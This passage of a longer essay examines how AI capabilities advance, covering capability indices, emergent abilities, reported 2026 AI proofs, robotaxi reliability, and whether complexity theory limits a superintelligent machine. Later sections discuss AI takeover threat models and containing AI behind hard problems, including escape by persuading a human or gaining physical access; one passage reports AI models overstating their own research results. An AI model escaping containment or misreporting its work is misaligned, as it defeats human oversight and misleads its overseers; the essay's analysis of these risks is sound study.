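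The steady rise in the index therefore combined at least two kinds of progress. At OpenAI, most of the gains up to late 2025 came from later stages of training, and pretraining began to improve quickly only with the company's newer models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss record and noted that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among downloadable models with the same pretraining loss, index scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall.

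There are several possible explanations for the bend in OpenAI's curve. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is used up. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the bend may come from how OpenAI measured the loss, though Mowshowitz doubts it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. This might explain why the loss broke its trend but broader measures of capability did not.

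### A smooth average of sudden changes

An index can rise steadily even when what a model can do changes abruptly. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts five tasks of increasing difficulty, and its ability rises four points at a time. At 14 points a year, each step takes about three and a half months. The model succeeds half the time when its ability equals a task's difficulty, 88% of the time when its ability is two points above, and 12% when it is two points below.

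| Ability | Task A (152) | Task B (156) | Task C (160) | Task D (164) | Task E (168) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 154 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 158 | 100% | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 162 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 12% | 0% | 60% |
| 166 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 12% | 80% |
| 170 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

The average rises by about 20 percentage points at nearly every step. But on each task, the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding in a single step. Someone who cares only about task D sees no progress for almost a year, and then the model can suddenly do it.

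The average rises smoothly here because the difficulties are evenly spaced. If there were no tasks between B and E, the average would stop rising for a while even though the model's ability continued to grow. To predict when a model will manage a particular task, a forecaster needs to know how difficult that task is for the model. People often judge this by how difficult the task is for them, which can be misleading. For example, multiplying two six-digit numbers is about as easy for a pocket calculator as multiplying two two-digit ones.

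### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about such sudden changes a few years ago. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

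Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently, gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per digit it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Gradual improvement on single digits therefore looks like a sudden ability to do sums. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit or used much larger tests, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

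This explanation works well for arithmetic, but the jump still matters, because a bank can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits correct. Many other practical tasks also require a fully correct answer. A program with one serious bug may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later found that some jumps remain even with gradual scoring. They trained models of several sizes, and performance on certain tasks stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell below a particular level, then began to rise. A developer could use such a threshold to predict when an ability would appear, but only after locating the threshold. Reinforcement learning has since made pretraining loss less useful for such predictions, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows. Mowshowitz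 quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss curve.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether experts can predict such changes, because its hardest problems were well known in advance and a proof checker can confirm a solution.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. For seven points, the best arrangement is a regular hexagon with a point in the middle, which has 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and the model found arrangements that exceed his limit. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems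 Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

Lance Fortnow was impressed but expected few further results of this kind. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 10 June 2026, he wrote that there is "a huge chasm" between Erdős's conjectures and the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when he wrote. He added that for every problem AI had solved, there were hundreds on which people had tried it without progress. He also could not get a model to write a complete Lean proof of a trivial fact about the class P.

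The sequence continued as follows:

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture disproved |
| 1 August | Ten further advances, including three more Erdős problems |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem solved |
| October | Several hundred papers, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found a flow that blows up. Lean confirmed the proof. This was 90 days after Fortnow's post.

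The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to the hypothesis, certain solutions of an equation, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. An earlier AI proof had shown that they are at most 3/8 away from it. This partial result means that the standard estimate of the number of primes up to n is off by at most roughly n^(7/8). The full hypothesis implies a limit of roughly √n, which is about a billion times smaller when n is 10²⁴. Aaronson writes that the partial result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have.

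The night before the full proof appeared, someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI would need several more years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He replied that nobody could be sure of such things any more. One commenter on his blog had bet a penny that the hypothesis would be resolved by the end of 2027.

Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics* dates the start of the upheaval to about mid-May, and Quanta reports that many mathematicians speak of a phase transition. On the capabilities index, the best public score rose by about 12 points between April and November, which was faster than before but not a sudden jump. These descriptions are compatible, because the problems that Fortnow placed on opposite sides of a chasm may have been only a few points apart for a model, even though people needed far more knowledge and time for one than for the other. The partial results also show that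 progress on a single famous problem can come in stages, although they gave very little warning.

The results also depended on growing inputs. Ten thousand agents use a lot of computing, and a large number of attempts can make a change in ability look more abrupt. Suppose 10,000 agents work independently, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If a better model raises each agent's chance to one in a thousand, at least one is almost certain to succeed. Real agents share their work, so the numbers would differ, but a modest improvement in each agent could still make a hopeless problem easy.

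Fortnow's warning about failures still matters, because people hear much less about the problems AI fails to solve than about those it solves. His forecast was specifically about P versus NP, which remains open. But his evidence from Lean became outdated within months, when AI models produced complete Lean proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. Similarly, the exponent of matrix multiplication fell much further in two months than in the previous 36 years.

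### Cars that were always five years away

Many forecasts about driverless cars were too optimistic, whereas the experts who doubted that computers would soon master Go were too cautious. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. None of these things happened on time.

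Driverless cars did arrive, though. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo, Google's sister company, now provides more than half a million rides a week. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers. The cars still make strange mistakes. On 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026.

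Part of the delay came from how reliable a car has to be. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. It would complete an ordinary test drive almost every time, so a demonstration would look convincing. But a fleet of these cars giving half a million rides a week, averaging five miles each, would make 250 such mistakes a week. Reducing that to one a week would take a 250-fold improvement, which a passenger would barely notice. Engineers could make steady progress for years before the cars were good enough to sell.

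An AI that searches for proofs doesn't need this kind of reliability. If 9,999 agents fail and one succeeds, Lean can identify the correct proof, and the failures don't matter. A self-driving car gets only one attempt at each junction. So a model may be far better than people at one task and still not be good enough at another that people find easy.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A plausible reason is that when a program can check answers automatically, developers can use enormous amounts of computing to train on those tasks and to search for solutions. Extra attempts are much less useful when someone has to judge whether an essay is wise or a research plan is promising, because a person must still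 find the good one.

A test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) partly supports this view. Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method that would perform as well as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

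The two original models have almost the same score on Epoch's index, 161 and 162, so nobody could have predicted from the index that one would do several times better than the other, or that both would do badly. The test covers only one method, so it can't show how often models would fail at such work. It also isn't a purely open-ended task, because a program can measure how well a training method performs. The harder part was deciding which of many possible ideas were worth an expensive experiment.

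METR's estimate for Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't contradict this result. AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people still choose most of the research directions. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to do more than this, and thinks it could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

Fortnow's chasm lasted three months, so the one Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe may not last for years. But easy, reliable checking helped AI cross the first, and nobody has an equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a research idea is worth a year's work. Generating 10,000 ideas won't help much if the model can't distinguish the good ones from the bad.

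## Do these limits constrain a more intelligent machine?

Some people use complexity theory to argue that a machine far more intelligent than people would achieve little more than people do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most useful tasks, such as planning and design, contain NP-hard problems.
2. NP-hard problems take exponential time, so anyone can solve only small examples of them.
3. A more intelligent machine can therefore solve only slightly larger examples than people can.
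4. Solving slightly larger examples brings slightly larger rewards, which never add up to much.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, set out a longer version in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to refute it.

### Who makes the argument

Gwern mainly argues against the technologist Ramez Naam, who applied the argument to AI systems that design better AI systems. Naam concluded that if the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

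His figure, √2 divided by 2, assumes that the team could only design a mind as intelligent as itself, but in his example the team has just designed one twice as intelligent. With that corrected, the AI's first successor would be 1.4 times as intelligent as the AI. Later successors would gain less and less, levelling off at four times the team's intelligence.

Gwern objects that Naam assumes every generation has the same amount of computing. If a designer's output depends on intelligence multiplied by computing, and computing doubles with each generation, then intelligence ends up doubling too. Even in the version where intelligence levels off, the resulting machine is much more intelligent than the people who started the process.

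Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on those problems "need never fear for lack of work". In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson calls a similar inference a very common misunderstanding. If P differs from NP, computers have no fast general method for finding proofs, but human mathematicians have never had one either.

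The post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives everyday examples of NP-hard problems, such as packing a suitcase, seating wedding guests and arranging a meeting. A quick method usually gives a decent answer, but the computation needed to improve it can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. These everyday examples are often too small for that to matter. For instance, there are about a million ways to choose which of twenty items to pack in a suitcase, and a computer can check them all in a moment.

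Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, points out in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that "intelligence" has no mathematical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about what an intelligent machine could do. Hardness does have one, and it applies to every possible program, however clever. Adams thinks people who call for extreme measures against AI should have to support them with something equally rigorous. He also suggests using hard problems to contain AI systems.

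The investment firm Pebblebed published the essay on its website. Adams suspects that money and prestige have attracted some charlatans to AI safety, but investors can also have a financial interest in AI regulation.

His point about definitions also limits his own argument. A hardness theorem applies to a precisely stated problem. To argue that the theorem constrains a machine's plans, someone would have to show that the plans require solving that problem.

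### Two planners

Suppose two planners face the same series of yes-or-no choices, and each looks for the best plan by checking every combination. One can check about a billion combinations, which covers 30 choices. The other has 1,000 times as much computing power and can check about a trillion, which covers 40. If both planners became a million times faster, they would cover 50 and 60 choices, still a difference of ten.

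This supports the claim that a more powerful machine can solve only slightly larger examples, but only if both planners have to check every combination. Hardness proofs concern the worst case, and Gwern replies that real problems are often much easier. A planner may be able to rule out most combinations without checking them, as programs already do with delivery routes and logic formulas.

Suppose the weaker planner learns to discard bad options early, so that each choice multiplies its work by 1.2 instead of 2. Its billion checks now cover about 114 choices, compared with the stronger planner's 40. Much of what people call intelligence is this ability to rule out options without searching them, which the argument from complexity omits by treating intelligence as extra computing for the same search. AlphaZero played better chess than Deep Blue while examining thousands of times fewer positions.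 But a planner with bad judgement can discard the best plan, as KataGo did when it ignored the threat to its ring of stones.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* (artificial general intelligence) makes a shorter version of this reply. Hardness results mostly concern methods that solve every case of a problem exactly, but a planner faces one particular case, which may have a pattern it can use. A commenter on the post notes that engineers design engines and computer processors without trying every possible design, though someone who didn't know this might have guessed it was impossible.

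Complexity theory has some practical use in understanding the limits of AI, contrary to the post's conclusion. A proof that no fast general method exists can save a planner from looking for one, and for some problems it also rules out any fast method guaranteed to get close to the best answer.

Gwern's next reply is that a planner rarely needs the best answer. Shipping companies make money with routes that are slightly too long. If a plan that is 99% as good as the best one is easy to find, people and the machine will both find it, and the machine can gain at most about 1% by searching further. The machine can therefore do well without finding the best plan, but it loses most of its advantage over people.

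A planner can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that it can always determine its location. Someone who can't find the best way to fill a suitcase can take a second one. Theorems about packing don't rule this out, because they assume the suitcase is fixed.

Gwern's remaining replies on this point are weaker. One is that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two machines facing the same kind of growth in work can still differ enormously in speed. Another is that a powerful machine could obtain more computers. But the two-planner example already includes extra computing, which adds only ten more choices. Speed and hardware help much more on problems where the work grows slowly.

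### When ten choices decide a contest

The last step of the argument is that planning slightly further ahead brings a slightly larger reward. Suppose the two planners are opponents, and one of their options leads to disaster after a certain number of choices. The table shows what happens if both search exhaustively.

| Disaster comes after | Planner who sees 30 choices ahead | Planner who sees 40 ahead | Advantage |
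|---|---|---|---|
| 20 choices | avoids it | avoids it | none |
| 35 choices | may walk into it | avoids it, or sets it as a trap | possibly decisive |
| 100 choices | can't see it | can't see it | none |

In a long contest, the planners face many such situations, and the stronger planner needs only a few of them to fall in the middle row. In chess, for example, one serious mistake can lose the game, however good the other moves were.

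Experiments with games suggest how much extra computing helps. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. A program with twice its opponent's computing won about two thirds of the time. Jones suggested that each player might in effect draw a strategy from a pool whose size is proportional to its computing, with the better strategy winning. By that rule, a program with 1,000 times its opponent's computing would win about 99.9% of games.

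According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), multiplying training compute by a given factor adds the same number of rating points on every size of Hex board that Jones tested. Larger boards are much harder to play perfectly, but having more compute than an opponent helped just as much on them.

Hex may be unusual, as Jones warned. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found that strength also rose with computing in Connect Four and Pentago, but considerably more slowly than in Hex. For chess, the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted implies that 1,000 times the computing adds about 726 rating points, enough to average a score of about 98% against a player without the increase.

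The advantage can also build up over repeated contests. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating, about 2882, with a rating of 3358 for Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Under the rating formula, Komodo would score an average of 94% per game against him. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

Much smaller advantages need many more repetitions. A planner that wins 51% of the time has only a 58% chance of winning most of 101 independent contests, but about a 98% chance of winning most of 10,000. It also has to survive its losses. If a single defeat would end the series, it has almost no chance of reaching the end.

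Outside games, opponents seldom start with equal resources. The Go player Shin Jin-seo beat the program KataGo when given a two-stone head start, although he would probably have lost without it. People who control the money, factories and power stations have a much larger head start over a machine that controls none of them. How long they would keep it depends partly on how much of that control they give to machines.

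People could also use the same tools as the AI. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the relevant contest is between an AI with its own long-term goals and people who have powerful AI systems. If the weaker planner can rent the stronger one's computers, the ten-choice margin disappears.

Chess gives some reason to doubt that people would keep up this way. For years, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but Gwern reports that by 2018 the person added nothing. If something similar happened in business or war, people could stay competitive only by following their programs' advice without being able to judge it, so they would need some other reason to trust those programs.

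### What brains suggest

Gwern thinks the history of animal intelligence shows that adding neurons can have large consequences despite diminishing returns. A cat has about 760 million neurons, roughly 11 times as many as a mouse, but isn't obviously 11 times as clever. Humans have about 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat. Each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet humans have driven many other species to extinction and travelled to the Moon.

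Neuron counts are a crude measure, since elephants have about three times as many as people. Barak and Edelman also argue that people achieved most of their success with the same brains that hunter-gatherers had, by sharing knowledge through language, printing and eventually the internet. In their view, Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and had more previous work to build on.

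If they are right, a larger brain matters less than Gwern's comparison suggests. But knowledge is also very easy to share between machines. A Go champion needs 15 years or more of training and can't pass most of that skill on to anyone else, while a company can copy a trained program onto another computer in minutes.

### Problems that are hard in practice too

A complexity theorist who commented on Gwern's essay agreed that the usual objections about worst cases and constant factors are valid, but said that many problems that theory suggests should be hard are hard in practice. Airlines put great effort into scheduling flights but probably never find the best schedule. Working out the exact result of perfect play from a random Go position might be impossible even for a computer the size of the galaxy.

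The theorist didn't think these limits would protect people from a hostile machine. An AI can beat every human at Go without solving the game. But the theorist concluded that people shouldn't think of such a machine as all-powerful, because it might be unable to do some of what it most wants to do, such as predict how the world will respond to its political moves.

Aaronson's *P ?= NP* (2017) adds that everyday experience makes quick methods look better than they are, because people don't attempt searches they expect to be hopeless. One of its examples was a brute-force search for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no more than a billion lines. Nine years later, Anthropic's models produced a proof well within that limit. They didn't use brute force, so Aaronson's claim still holds, but a search that is hopeless by brute force may be possible for someone who knows where to look.

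Chaotic systems are a stronger example, because clever search can't replace a missing measurement. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. A player who could measure the ball's position 1,000 times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that a limit on an arbitrarily intelligent machine also applies to anything less intelligent, including people.

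Barak and Edelman extend this argument to business and politics. They expect AI to outperform people at engineering and much of science, where people can judge work on its own merits. But the further ahead a plan reaches, the more it depends on events that nobody can predict. If an unpredictable event after 20 choices changes everything that follows, a planner who sees 40 choices ahead has no advantage over one who sees 30.

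Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, while the chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and earned about three times as much. They would expect chief executives to score at the very top of the range if the ability to process information were the key to running a large company.

This is weak evidence about machines. The scores cover only the narrow range of human ability, and medical schools select for test results more directly than company boards do. A machine might also have whatever other skills made those executives successful. The general point about unpredictable events has much better support, because weather forecasters face the same difficulty.

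The post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that this argument would also rule out human planning, yet people carry out long plans in the same chaotic world. To show that a machine could do no better, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the world's regularities, and scientific progress suggests that they haven't.

A planner can also control an unstable system instead of predicting it. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Sometimes avoiding the unstable part is enough. One commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that only a fool gets into situations that take genius to handle. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that a machine would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

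These replies work better for some plans than for others. People can build a dam without knowing which day it will rain, but the vibration that stabilizes some physical systems can't stabilize an election or a war. A machine that avoids unpredictable events must also give up any plan that depends on them, so chaos still limits what it can do. Chaos seems to limit long political schemes much more than tasks like weapon design, where the designer can test and correct the work along the way.

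### Containing AI with hard problems

Encryption shows how a hard problem can stop a much more powerful opponent. Suppose the weaker planner can try 2⁷⁰ keys and the stronger one 2⁸⁰. If the key has 128 bits and there is no shortcut, the stronger planner can try fewer than one in 200 trillion of the possible keys. The owner can cancel the stronger planner's extra computing power by adding ten bits to the key.

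The margin is useless here because a nearly correct key opens nothing, and the defender can make the problem harder with almost no effort. Most tasks lack these properties. Adams wants people to surround AI systems with obstacles that have them, though he doesn't claim to know exactly how.

Adams's proposal depends on unproven assumptions. He contrasts "settled theorems" about hardness with vague ideas about intelligence, but no theorem shows that public-key encryption is secure. In April 2026 he wrote that serious people were mostly not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete. By December, AI models had helped find weaknesses in some cryptography that protects the internet, and had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Neither result shows that strong encryption is impossible, but a system for containing AI shouldn't rely on an assumption that AI may disprove before people do.

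An opponent may also avoid solving the hard problem. Gwern points to the NSA's methods, which Edward Snowden's leaks revealed in 2013. The agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped cables and stole keys, so it often didn't need to break the encryption.

The complexity theorist replied that people could build simple devices that only edit and encrypt text. A machine would then have to break the encryption or get physical access to a device. This seems the most promising form of Adams's idea, because it gives people fewer routes of attack to guard against. It would be harder to apply to an AI that people want to use, since they have to read what it writes, and it might persuade one of them to let it out.

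### Three different conclusions

People on both sides of this debate often conflate three conclusions. The first is that no machine can do everything. This is true without any unproved hypothesis, because Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. Gwern agrees that machines can't be all-powerful. In the comments on the post about everyday NP-hard problems, its author said that complexity provides a "soft limit" in some circumstances, and that this was roughly the intended point.

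These limits also don't rule out a machine that far exceeds people, because people face the same limits. Aaronson stresses that the problems theorists call intractable appear to be at least as hard for humans as for computers. How far a machine could exceed people depends on how far people are from the limit. In noughts and crosses they have reached it, since any careful adult can force a draw, so a superhuman player is impossible. In chess and Go they were a long way from it, although nobody knew that until machines overtook them. For most kinds of scientific and political work, nobody knows how much room for improvement is left.

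The third, that no machine can be dangerous, wouldn't follow even if machines could never exceed people. A million copies of a program with ordinary human abilities could do great harm without solving any problem that people can't. Aaronson (2017) wrote that robots wouldn't need to solve NP problems in polynomial time to defeat humanity, only to have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people inherited from evolution.

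Gwern's replies show that complexity theory doesn't rule out a dangerous machine, but they don't show that one is likely. That depends on what the machine is trying to do, which systems it can reach and who is able to stop it. Gwern acknowledges that deriving limits on AI from computing resources would require a much more detailed analysis of how extra computing improves performance on particular tasks and what that performance would achieve in the world. Researchers have measured the first of these fairly well for board games, but nobody has comparable measurements for running a company or winning a war.
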